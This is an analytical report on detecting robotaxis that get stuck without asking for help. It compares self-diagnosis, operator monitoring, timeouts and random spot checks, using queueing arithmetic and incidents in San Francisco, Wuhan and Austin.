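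### Estimating what self-diagnosis misses

The same checks can test self-diagnosis. For every stuck vehicle that a check finds, the company looks up whether the vehicle had already asked for help. If 40,000 checks find 40 stuck vehicles, and 10 of them had sent no request, then:

share not reported ≈ 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

With 40 cases, the 95% range is roughly 14% to 40%. The method depends on choosing vehicles at random, because a vehicle must be equally likely to be checked whether or not it has asked for help. Complaints from passengers and police are not a substitute, because they come disproportionately from busy places.

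The 25% is a share of stuck time rather than of cases, and the difference can be large. Suppose 1 case in 10 goes unreported. The unreported cases last 50 minutes each, because no help comes, and the others last 5. Unreported cases then account for:

(1 × 50) ÷ (1 × 50 + 9 × 5) ≈ 53% of stuck time

A company that used this figure uncorrected would conclude that its software misses half of all cases, when it actually misses a tenth. To correct the figure, the company can look up each case's total duration and give a 50-minute case a tenth of the weight of a 5-minute one.

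Some vehicles get stuck and start moving again between two checks. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) deals with systems that keep no count of failures but have an indicator an inspector can read, such as total repair time. If the reading has not changed since the last inspection, no failure occurred in between. The operations centre could keep a similar running total for each vehicle, counting the minutes in which it got no nearer to its destination. Traffic jams would also add to this total, so a rise would be a reason to look at the trip record, not proof that the vehicle had been stuck.

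### Checking risky vehicles more often

Some vehicles are more likely to get stuck than others, so equal chances waste some effort. Suppose 300 vehicles are near roadworks or stadiums, and each is nine times as likely to get silently stuck as any of the other 2,700. Each group then produces half of the cases. With random checks and a tenth of the assistants' time, the average delays are:

| How often assistants check a high-risk vehicle | Delay for high-risk vehicles | Delay for the others | Average over all cases |
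|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the others | 71 minutes | 71 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 3 times as often | 29 minutes | 86 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 9 times as often | 14 minutes | 129 minutes | 71 minutes |
| They check no others | 7 minutes | No limit | No limit |

Average delay is lowest when the company checks each vehicle at a rate proportional to the square root of its risk, a rule that Cohen and colleagues credit to Kleinrock. Checking in direct proportion to risk gives the same average delay as ignoring risk, but it keeps the largest product of risk and delay as small as possible.

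Sampling by risk also distorts the estimates unless the company corrects for it. Suppose a tenth of the fleet is high-risk, and 0.9% of those vehicles and 0.1% of the others are silently stuck, or 0.18% of the whole fleet. Under the square-root rule, a quarter of the checks go to the high-risk group, so 0.30% of checks find a silently stuck vehicle. To estimate the fleet's rate correctly, the company must calculate each group's rate separately and weight it by the group's share of the fleet.

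The comparison with self-reports needs the same correction. If vehicles near roadworks report 90% of their cases and the others report 50%, the true share missed is 30%, assuming that both groups have the same number of cases and that all cases last equally long. But the checks find three cases near roadworks for every one elsewhere, so the uncorrected figure is 20%, which makes self-diagnosis look better than it is.

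No correction can account for vehicles that have no chance of being selected. If the risk score comes from the driving software, a car that has misread its surroundings may score as safe, and spot checks are meant to find this type of failure. The company should therefore reserve some of the checks, perhaps a fifth, for vehicles picked at random from the whole fleet, with an equal chance for each.

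### What companies and regulators do now

Robotaxi companies already review random samples of requests for help. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey describes "random internal audits of help request cases", in which senior staff judge whether an operator acted correctly. Waymo's team leads use "quality assurance sampled events" in monthly coaching sessions. Interiano wrote that Aurora reviews recorded sessions, and recording starts when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool. These reviews can show how well people answer requests, but they cannot include a vehicle that never sent one.

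Waymo also randomly tests 45% of its remote assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. The company evidently doesn't rely on impaired employees to report themselves, and the same reasoning would support random checks of its cars.

The practical obstacles seem small. Tesla's operators cannot connect to a vehicle at will, but the internal software that assigns their connections could presumably assign spot checks too. Privacy need not be a barrier either. Motional's agents see only through the exterior cameras and sensors, which would be enough to judge whether a car is stuck.

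A company could also have reviewers examine ten random minutes of logged driving, whether or not the car had asked for help. This would be too late to rescue anyone, but it would produce the same estimates without taking assistants away from live requests.

Hong Kong's Transport Department goes further than reviewing requests. It examines monthly reports from companies testing driverless vehicles and sends staff for on-site inspections, RTHK (2026) reported in July. According to The Standard's *Airport Island cleared for fully driverless vehicle trials*, the department will also monitor operations at the remote control centre for Baidu Apollo's fully driverless tests. Neither report describes the inspections as random or mentions a search for stuck vehicles. The trials cover 65 vehicles in all, so one person could check each for 10 seconds and finish in 11 minutes.

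No company or regulator is known to have published a programme of random checks on driverless vehicles that have raised no alarm. Some companies may run one privately, since they keep most of their procedures confidential. For now, the case for spot checks rests on inspection theory and arithmetic rather than results from a fleet.

A city could send observers to random streets to count stuck robotaxis, but the observers could not tell which cars had already asked for help, because only the companies have that information.

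## How real vehicles got stuck and who noticed first

A bystander cannot tell whether a stopped robotaxi has requested help, but after a serious incident, hearings, investigations and company statements usually reveal part of the answer. This evidence helps with a disagreement about where the failure lies. Koopman worries most about the car that should have requested help and did not. Waymo says that during the San Francisco blackout its cars did request help, but people were slow to answer. A company needs better detection, on the car or outside it, if its cars fail to request help, and more staff or cars that send fewer requests if the requests go unanswered.

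The useful facts about each incident are therefore what the car's software had recognised, whether the car asked for help, who outside the car noticed first, and how long they took to notice.

### San Francisco: cars that asked and waited

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars handled this at first and, by the company's count, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, though at some of them the software first sent a remote assistant a confirmation request. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors in March 2026 that these requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. He said answers took longer than usual and some cars stayed where they were, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

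The best-known figure from that night, 1,593, counts stoppages rather than cars, and one car can stop several times. It comes from Waymo's data on the affected area for the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Frances Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car. SFCTA nevertheless writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, nearly twice as many as Waymo says were there.

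The figure does give a minimum for the time lost:

1,593 stoppages × 2 minutes ≈ 53 hours

The true total must be higher, since two minutes was the shortest stop counted. Some of the cars may also have been standing in the same gridlock as everybody else. People had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, in about 4% of the stoppages. The rest ended some other way, for example because an answer arrived or the traffic cleared.

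It is tempting to conclude that Waymo just had too few people, but the average load seems to have been manageable. Spread over those 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 640 an hour. If every crossing had produced a request, and each answer had taken one minute, the 70 assistants would have spent this share of their time on them:

640 ÷ (70 × 60) ≈ 15%

The count of 7,000 may leave out junctions where cars got stuck, and the same 70 assistants also served Waymo's other cities. Even so, a steady flow at this rate would not have produced a backlog. Waymo plausibly blames a concentrated spike. If half of the requests had arrived within one hour, they would have filled 83% of the assistants' time in that hour, not counting any requests from Phoenix or Los Angeles. Answers may also have taken much longer than a minute in gridlocked streets, and cars may have repeated their requests. Waymo could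 use its logs to tell these explanations apart, but the published totals are not detailed enough to do so.

Axios reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so some cars may have been unable to send a request. The figure of 1,593 does not separate cars without a signal from those waiting for an answer.

People in the city noticed the problem almost immediately but had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that her staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo executives himself and got through quickly. According to SFCTA, Waymo explained that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed its responses to both the cars and the hotline. Meanwhile, Waymo vehicles delayed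 an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the outage had begun.

Waymo had another delay between learning that individual cars needed answers and deciding to take the whole fleet off the road. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It suspended the service only after PG&E's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic. Waymo has since changed its rule so that a car in a regional outage can proceed without waiting for an answer.

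San Francisco is the strongest evidence that unanswered requests are the bigger problem, because no other recorded incident involved so many stoppages. However, most of what is known about which cars asked for help, and when, comes from Waymo, and slow answers are probably a less embarrassing explanation for a robotaxi company than software that cannot tell when it is stuck. Waymo's account still fits the sequence of events, since the cars managed while there were few requests and began to block junctions as the number grew.

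### Wuhan: a fault on the screen and no help

About 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. The counts vary slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* gives more than 100, while The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the first hundred days after the outage, gives 80 to 100.

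The software in at least some of the cars had detected a problem. One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in about five minutes. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes this passenger at greater length. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and suggested getting out.

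*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, by Wang Zhen, describes how Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. His app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered his calls. About half an hour later, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, apparently about the same man, reports that he called the police after the phone on the rear-seat screen kept disconnecting. At around 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the edge of the road, and at around 11 the police and an Apollo Go driver reached him.

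Lu's car could evidently still drive, since by Wang Zhen's account it moved to the roadside after the SOS system finally responded. It had stood in a lane of fast traffic for a long time with no mechanical reason to. Another passenger, Zhou, said her car warned her of a fault and asked her not to open the doors, then drove on for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road. A traffic officer who happened to pass by helped her out.

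So the cars had detected a problem and alerted the people inside. It is unclear whether their reports also reached Baidu. A customer service agent told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that they could look into the matter only with a vehicle number, and claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction. That is weak evidence of what the operations centre knew, because customer service agents may be the last to hear. The first definite time in the public record is 8:57 p.m., when Wuhan's traffic police say they started receiving calls.

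Even the length of the delay is uncertain. HK01 reports that Lu had been trapped for nearly two hours when his car moved at around ten. If so, it stopped soon after eight, and about 100 cars may have begun to fail well before the first call to the police. Wang Zhen says the whole journey took nearly two hours, which would fit a stop at around nine.

The cause remains disputed. The police spoke of a "system failure" on the night. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost their connection to the cloud, which triggered a minimal-risk stop. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* relays reports from Nikkei Asia and Reuters that preliminary findings instead showed that Baidu engineers had, without authorisation,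 ordered the moving cars to stop where they were to collect data.

NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In early September, when Apollo Go had resumed service in some outer districts of Wuhan, FintecDaily wrote that the company had still not disclosed the cause.

If the connection failed, the cars had detected that they could not continue but could not report it, and better self-diagnosis would not have helped. If engineers stopped them by command, the cars were following instructions, and the company should have known about the stop before anybody else. Neither of these two main explanations involves a car failing to detect its own trouble. A mandatory Chinese standard, which 凤凰网科技 says had reached its final draft in June, would address connection failures by requiring the driving system to work out a reasonable response on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance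 fails.

Police reported no injuries, although Wang Zhen mentions videos of cars that had been rear-ended. A car stopped in heavy traffic is dangerous to the people inside it even if its screen shows a clear message.

### Austin: the right question and the wrong answer

A prompt answer is no use if it is wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on such a road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based on video evidence:

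1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, on the Waymo car's side of the road.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

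Nobody was hurt. Up to the fifth step, the software had worked as supporters of self-diagnosis would want. It had stopped the vehicle, flagged its uncertainty, and sent a precise question about the right thing. Without that question, the vehicle might have stayed stopped until the bus folded in its signs.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wondered whether the assistant held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The assistant probably did hold a US licence, because the Waymo assistants who don't need one work overseas and this one was in Michigan. The possibility of a slow connection is harder to assess, because NTSB gives no times for the question or the answer. NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

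Five human drivers passed the same bus, so they did no better than the assistant. But the episode weakens the assumption that answering a request solves the problem. A company that measured only how fast its staff replied would count this exchange as a success. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras to record vehicles that fail to stop, caught the error. It had been reporting Waymo cars for similar violations since the start of the school year. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The update may have improved the software, but updating a car does not correct an assistant's mistake.

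### Software that found nothing wrong

Koopman's concern fits another group of incidents much better. The cars were not stuck, but their software failed to recognise that it could not handle the situation. The same failure can prevent a stuck car from reporting that it is stuck.

The most serious example happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after such a collision.

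The car should have stayed where it was, even though it would have blocked a lane and passers-by might have taken it for another stranded robotaxi. A rule that cars should clear the road promptly is sensible if the software has correctly identified what happened, but otherwise it is dangerous.

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is more recent and less serious. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 that were weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from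 freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. The November entries happened despite the corrective actions that followed. A kind of dead end that nobody has noticed yet is a harder problem than this one, which Waymo knew about, had examples of, and had already tried to fix.

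Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Any one of three human drivers might have seen the cones and hesitated, but cars with the same software are more likely to repeat the same mistake.

Neither CBS News nor Kelety mentions a request for help from any of these cars. Kelety quotes Waymo as saying that the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. People in the cars or on the road noticed the problem. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a May incident, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone with police behind it, before eventually leaving the freeway. Passengers may misjudge speed, but they are very unlikely to miss police lights.

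Waymo's next recall, on 20 November, covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan sees a common thread: driving is partly social, and people improvise order when the usual rules stop applying. Hand-directed junctions matter in blackouts too, because a car that now proceeds through a dark junction without asking may meet a police officer directing traffic.

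Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets alone. The handful of wrong turns into roadworks is small by comparison, but it includes only the mistakes that somebody saw.

### Found by police, firefighters and other drivers

Emergency workers often discover that a driverless car has a problem because it is in their way. Fortune (2026) lists several cases involving Waymo. In Los Angeles in December 2025, a car drove into an active crime scene and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. In February 2026, one passed police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta, and a month later another blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting. In each case somebody probably noticed very quickly, since trained people were already there, but they still lost time dealing with the car.

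In San Francisco, the fire department's deputy chief, Pat Rabbitt, described a Waymo car that encroached on a scene where his crew was already working. A firefighter had to leave the job to deal with it. Carroll said that city responders had to move many stalled cars out of the way during the blackout. SFCTA counts at least 63 removals, of which first responders handled at least two directly. Both may be true if pushing a car aside to let a fire engine through does not count as a removal.

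City dispatch records could add clearance times, since a log of emergency calls can show when a caller first reported a car and when the crew left. The log cannot show when the car stopped or whether it had already sent its company a request for help. It would also contain only the cars that someone called about.

Videos on social media are even weaker evidence. Wilson (2026), in *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, reports one that a woman named Emily posted on TikTok in May. She was behind two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light and said she had sat through ten green lights before she called 911. According to the headline, she waited 50 minutes, though the video lasts only 91 seconds. Ten green lights in 50 minutes would be one every five minutes, which is slow for a traffic light, so the count or the duration may be inaccurate.

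Even if her account is accurate in every detail, the two cars may have been stuck without reporting it, leaving her, the driver behind, as the only one who noticed. They may also have both asked for help 49 minutes earlier and received no reply. Both cases would have looked the same from behind, so her video does not support either side of the argument.

### What the public record leaves out

Most of the stuck vehicles on record seem to have asked for help and got no answer. Up to about 800 cars were involved in San Francisco, and perhaps 100 in Wuhan had detected a fault. Only a few cars apparently never asked, such as the one that circled the Austin car park until its passenger phoned. But this count depends heavily on which cases become public.

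Suppose that in one year 1,000 cars wait too long for an answer and another 1,000 are silently stuck. A mass failure at busy junctions attracts cameras, so perhaps 1 in 10 of the unanswered cars gets into the news. Many silent cases would happen one at a time on quieter streets, and perhaps 1 in 100 becomes known. The public record would then contain 100 unanswered cars and 10 silent ones, although the two problems were equally common. If a silent case resolves itself, because a delivery van blocking the way drives off or the car picks another route, it leaves no report and possibly no trace that anyone at the company would think to look for.

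The bias could also run the other way. A car that waits four minutes for an answer on an ordinary day doesn't make the news either, though the company has every such delay in its logs. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't calculate what share of requests go unanswered, or tell whether San Francisco was a freak event or a large version of something that happens every week.

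Waymo called the number of stoppages during the blackout a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company in January for refusing to disclose it, The Voice of San Francisco reports, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. There is no comparable count for a normal Saturday, so it is hard to say how many of the 1,593 stoppages the blackout caused.

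Four timestamps for each stop would largely establish who noticed first: when the car last made progress, when it first asked for help, when somebody first answered, and when the first outside call came in. A long gap between the first two would suggest that the car was slow to recognize it was stuck, and a long gap between request and answer would suggest poor staffing. An outside call with no earlier request would identify a car that was stuck and had not said so. Companies presumably have the first three timestamps already, and cities have some of the records for the fourth.

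Until such data exist, the incidents support only a limited conclusion. Slow answers or broken connections cause most of the visible disruption when many cars fail together. A car that goes wrong on its own has more often failed to recognise the problem, and a passenger, a police officer or another driver has had to point it out.

### The cases side by side

| Incident | What the software had recognised | Did the car ask for help? | Who outside the car noticed first | Known times |
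|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights | Yes, by Waymo's account, and answers came late | Remote assistants, through the requests; city staff soon afterwards | 1,593 stops of at least 2 minutes; one city caller on hold for 53 minutes |
| Wuhan outage, March 2026 | A malfunction, shown on screen in some cars | Unknown | Passengers and other members of the public, as far as the record goes | First call to police at 8:57 p.m.; one passenger delayed for about 2 hours |
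| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | A possible school bus with active signals | Yes, and the answer was wrong | The school district, which reported the violation | Not published |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | A collision, but of the wrong kind | Not before it moved again | People at the scene | Seconds |
| Freeway closure near Burlingame, November 2026 | Apparently nothing wrong | No request reported | Probably road workers or police | Not published |
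| Austin car park, summer 2025 | Apparently nothing wrong | Apparently not | The passenger | Six laps before the call |
| Two Waymo cars at a traffic light, May 2026 (one TikTok video) | Unknown | Unknown | The driver behind, as far as she knew | 50 minutes, by her account |

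## How the safeguards compare when one vehicle fails and when hundreds do

A safeguard that works well for one stuck car may help little when a power cut stops hundreds. A fair comparison has to cover both cases and use the same measures for each safeguard: how soon it finds a stuck vehicle, how many false alarms it raises, how much staff time it takes, which failures it misses, and which faults would disable it and the other safeguards together.

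### One stopped car and one circling car

Suppose an empty robotaxi stops behind a row of parked cars at two in the morning and, as in the earlier example, mistakes them for a queue. If its own check has an overall limit of 60 seconds, as in Argo AI's design, it will request help when that time is up. Otherwise it may not request help until morning.

A progress timer at the operations centre runs out after five minutes, or after 20 if the centre allows extra time for queues and accepts the car's report that it is in one.

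If all 70 assistants did nothing but watch, with 43 vehicles each, they would find the car after about 11 minutes. A Coventry University study found that five vehicles per supervisor was workable, according to TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* At that ratio, the fleet would need 600 people on duty. If the assistants instead spent a tenth of their time on spot checks, using a reshuffled rotation, they would reach the car after 42 minutes on average and 143 at worst.

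The circling car is harder to catch because any timer that resets when the car moves will never run out, even one at the operations centre. Detecting it requires a check for repeated laps, or a limit that resets only when the car gets closer to its destination than it has been before. People can spot the car at a glance, but only if their display shows its recent path.

The table uses the invented rates from earlier examples, so small differences between its figures mean little.

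| | Self-diagnosis | Operator monitoring | Escalation timeout at the centre | Spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the car behind parked cars | 1 minute with an overall limit, otherwise no alarm | About 11 minutes | 5 minutes, or 20 if the centre accepts that it is in a queue | 42 minutes on average |
| Delay for the circling car | 200 seconds with a lap check; no alarm if movement resets the timer | About 4 minutes if the display shows its path | 5 minutes if only a new shortest distance resets the timer | 42 minutes on average, if the display shows its path |
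| False alarms | About 6 an hour per assistant if software explains 99% of stops | No measured rate | About 4 to 335 an hour for the whole fleet | About 2.5 an hour if 1 check in 1,000 is wrong |
| Staff time | Answering requests | All 70 assistants | Up to 6 assistants, at a minute per alarm | 7 assistants |
| Failures it can miss | Scenes that the driving software and the check both misread | Rare cases after hours of watching, and anything the display leaves out | Position errors that look like progress | Cases that begin and end between two checks |
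| What it shares with other safeguards | The car's sensors and software | Network, display and staff | Network, position data, map and staff | Network, display and staff |
| In a mass failure | Sends hundreds of requests at once | Stops if the operators have to answer requests | Raises alarms for cars already waiting for an answer | Stops unless the company reserves staff |

For a single vehicle, the timeout at the centre gives the most benefit for the effort of the three outside safeguards. With longer limits for recognised causes, it would raise about 52 false alarms an hour, fewer than one assistant could handle. Spot checks are slow to find an individual stuck car, but they are the only one of the three that also measures what the others miss.

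### How many assistants an ordinary day needs

Several researchers have modelled how many people an operations centre needs, mostly by treating it as a call centre. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, uses the Erlang C formula, which dates from 1917. The load, a, is the average number of requests that arrive in the time one person takes to answer one. With m people on duty, the chance that a new request has to wait is:

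P = B ÷ (a⁰/0! + a¹/1! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + B), where B = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

Suppose 1,500 vehicles are on the road and each asks for one minute of help twice an hour. That is 50 requests a minute, so a = 50. With 70 assistants, about 1 request in 200 has to wait, and those that do wait 3 seconds on average. Waymo reports that answers take seconds, as the formula would predict for a centre with this much spare capacity.

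Goodall applied the formula to all driving in the United States, supposing that every vehicle drove itself and asked for help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2018. The country would need 4,074 remote operators if each answer took one minute and 37,538 if it took ten. If vehicles asked once an hour instead, it would need between 1.4 million and 14.4 million.

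The number of operators needed therefore depends much more on how often vehicles request help than on the reliability target. Cutting the permitted failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion required only 6.3% more operators. Goodall warned that future vehicles might request help more often than the disengagement reports suggest, because the test cars had probably missed situations in which they needed a person.

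To model a sudden emergency, Goodall added a million vehicles to the road at the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests then had to wait, and Goodall reports an average wait of 8 seconds. The formula averages over all requests, so those that had to wait would have waited about 14 seconds on average. But the extra vehicles asked for help at the usual rate. In San Francisco, the fleet stayed the same size and the cars began asking more often. That is much harder to absorb, because a car that asks every five minutes instead of every 397 hours makes nearly 5,000 times as many requests.

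Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates that 147,000 vehicles might need a person at once if a government stopped all driverless traffic in Boston, for example by jamming wireless signals or marking roads as closed on digital maps. By the earlier model, the whole country would need only 19,072 operators across all shifts if each answer took five minutes, of whom roughly 5,600 would be on duty in the daytime. Those 5,600 would need more than two hours to answer each vehicle in Boston once.

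Requests also tend to arrive in groups. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a system in which a car that expects trouble creates a batch of tasks by sending several simulated versions of what may happen next, each to a different person. In this model, the staff needed grows in direct proportion to batch size but more slowly than the number of batches. The paper projects that Los Angeles, with about 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis, needs only about 1.8 times the staff.

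They mention disasters as another source of large batches, and their approximation is easy to apply to a street closure that stops 20 robotaxis together. Keep the average at 50 requests in progress, and aim for a 0.1% chance of having more requests than assistants:

- One at a time: 50 + 3.09 × √50 ≈ 72 assistants
- In groups of 20: 50 + 3.09 × √525 ≈ 121 assistants

The 50 is the average load, the square root is its standard deviation, and 3.09 standard deviations leave a 0.1% chance that the load exceeds the total. Daw and his co-authors offer this approximation only as a guide to intuition. They also conclude that treating batches as a higher rate of single requests always leads to hiring too few people.

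Other models cover remote driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that the best ratio of operators to trucks depends on fleet size, operating hours and the required level of service, and that demand is uneven over the working day. University of Minnesota's *Could Remote Drivers Be the Future of Ride Hailing?* describes a model in which a ride service with more vehicles than remote drivers can maintain or even improve its level of service. Both results depend on vehicles needing drivers at different times, but in a blackout all the vehicles need drivers at once.

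### A thousand cars with questions

The Erlang formula gives no answer once requests arrive faster than people can deal with them. It assumes that new requests keep coming however many are already waiting, so the queue would grow for ever. In a fleet, though, a car waiting for an answer makes no new requests, because it isn't driving up to new junctions. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source queue, and its average behaviour can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

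Suppose a power cut affects 1,000 vehicles, about the number Waymo had in San Francisco according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Each drives for 5 minutes on average, sends a question and stops until it receives an answer. All 70 assistants in the example fleet are available, and each answer takes 30 seconds.

1. Each assistant answers 2 requests a minute, so together they answer at most 140.
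2. If no car ever had to queue, each would ask once every 5.5 minutes, and the 1,000 cars would send about 182 requests a minute. This exceeds 140, so a queue forms and the assistants are always busy.
3. Once the queue has settled, cars drive off at 140 a minute. Each then drives for 5 minutes, so 140 × 5 = 700 cars are driving at any moment.
4. The other 300 are standing. Assistants are dealing with 70 of them, and 230 are in the queue.
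5. Cars leave this group of 300 at 140 a minute, so each spends 300 ÷ 140 ≈ 2.1 minutes in it.

The last three steps combine into one formula:

mean response time = 1,000/140 − 5 ≈ 2.1 minutes

If each answer takes 60 seconds, the assistants can give only 70 a minute, and the mean response time is 1,000/70 − 5 ≈ 9.3 minutes. That leaves 350 cars driving and 650 stopped.

| Time per answer | Answers per minute | Cars driving | Cars standing | Mean response time |
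|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 187 | 935 | 65 | 21 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 700 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 350 | 650 | 9.3 minutes |
| 120 seconds | 35 | 175 | 825 | 23.6 minutes |

These inputs are illustrative because, as Axios reported, no company has disclosed how often its assistants step in. The cars in this example would receive 8,400 answers an hour, a much heavier load than the average in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars crossed about 640 dark signals an hour.

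When each answer takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the number of standing cars rises from 65 to 300, because the assistants can no longer keep up. At 30 seconds, each assistant can handle 11 vehicles (the fan-out formula gives the same figure), and together they can handle 770. Each car beyond that adds one to the number standing. This fits Waymo's account of cars that coped in the afternoon and blocked junctions in the evening, although other explanations fit it too.

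Some of the assumptions are too optimistic. The example fleet's assistants also serve other cities, and if 20 of the 70 kept doing so, 500 cars would be stopped instead of 300. The 70 agents counted in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also include a team with a different role, so some may not be free for routine questions. Even an answer may not get a car moving. In his Stanford CIS post on the blackout, Smith warned that freeing robotaxis in the right order may be difficult if remote assistance treats each one as independent. For example, an assistant could spend 30 seconds answering the second car in a blocked line while the car ahead still keeps it from moving.

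The queue also interferes with the other safeguards. If each request takes 60 seconds to answer, nearly every waiting car would exceed a five-minute progress limit, and the centre's timer would raise about 70 alarms a minute for cars that had already requested help. An alert for a car that had not requested help would be mixed in with these. The centre can remove most of the redundant alarms by merging each one with the car's existing request.

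A company has several ways to shorten the queue in the 30-second example:

| Change | Cars standing |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 30 more assistants | About 90 |
| 300 cars leave the road | About 65 |
| Each car asks half as often | About 48 |

Extra assistants would have to start quickly, because the queue nearly reaches its full length within about 15 minutes. Cummings's proposal for backup remote operations would therefore need people already on shift elsewhere rather than staff on call at home.

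Taking 300 of the 1,000 cars off the road would reduce the number driving only from 700 to about 635. Waymo did something similar during the blackout. It told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). But each car needs a safe place to park, and it may have to cross more dark junctions to reach one.

Halving how often cars ask for help has the largest effect, and Waymo's later software update was meant to reduce such requests. This is safe only if the cars would have made the right decision without help. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a company can calculate in advance how many requests its staff can answer. But the number of requests depends on how the software behaves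 at a dark signal, so it is hard to separate management failures from software failures.

Cars that nobody can free remotely have to wait for tow trucks. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that several towing companies had a surge of requests from Waymo during the blackout. Evangelica Cuevas, who runs a towing company in Los Angeles, said that just finding a robotaxi had taken between 10 minutes and an hour. If ten crews had shared the 63 retrievals in San Francisco and each retrieval had taken an hour, the last car would have waited more than six hours. Cuevas also said that the $60 to $80 for a tow doesn't always cover fuel and labour. That gives towing companies little reason to keep spare trucks for nights when many cars get stuck.

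### Safeguards that fail together

It is tempting to combine safeguards by multiplying their miss rates. Take the on-board check that misses 52.5% of stuck situations, an outside timer that misses 10% and an operator who misses 40%:

52.5% × 10% × 40% = 2.1%

This is correct only if each safeguard is as likely to fail in the cases that the others miss as in any other case. Suppose that in 2% of stuck situations a single fault disables all three, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The miss rate is then:

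2% + (98% × 2.1%) ≈ 4.1%

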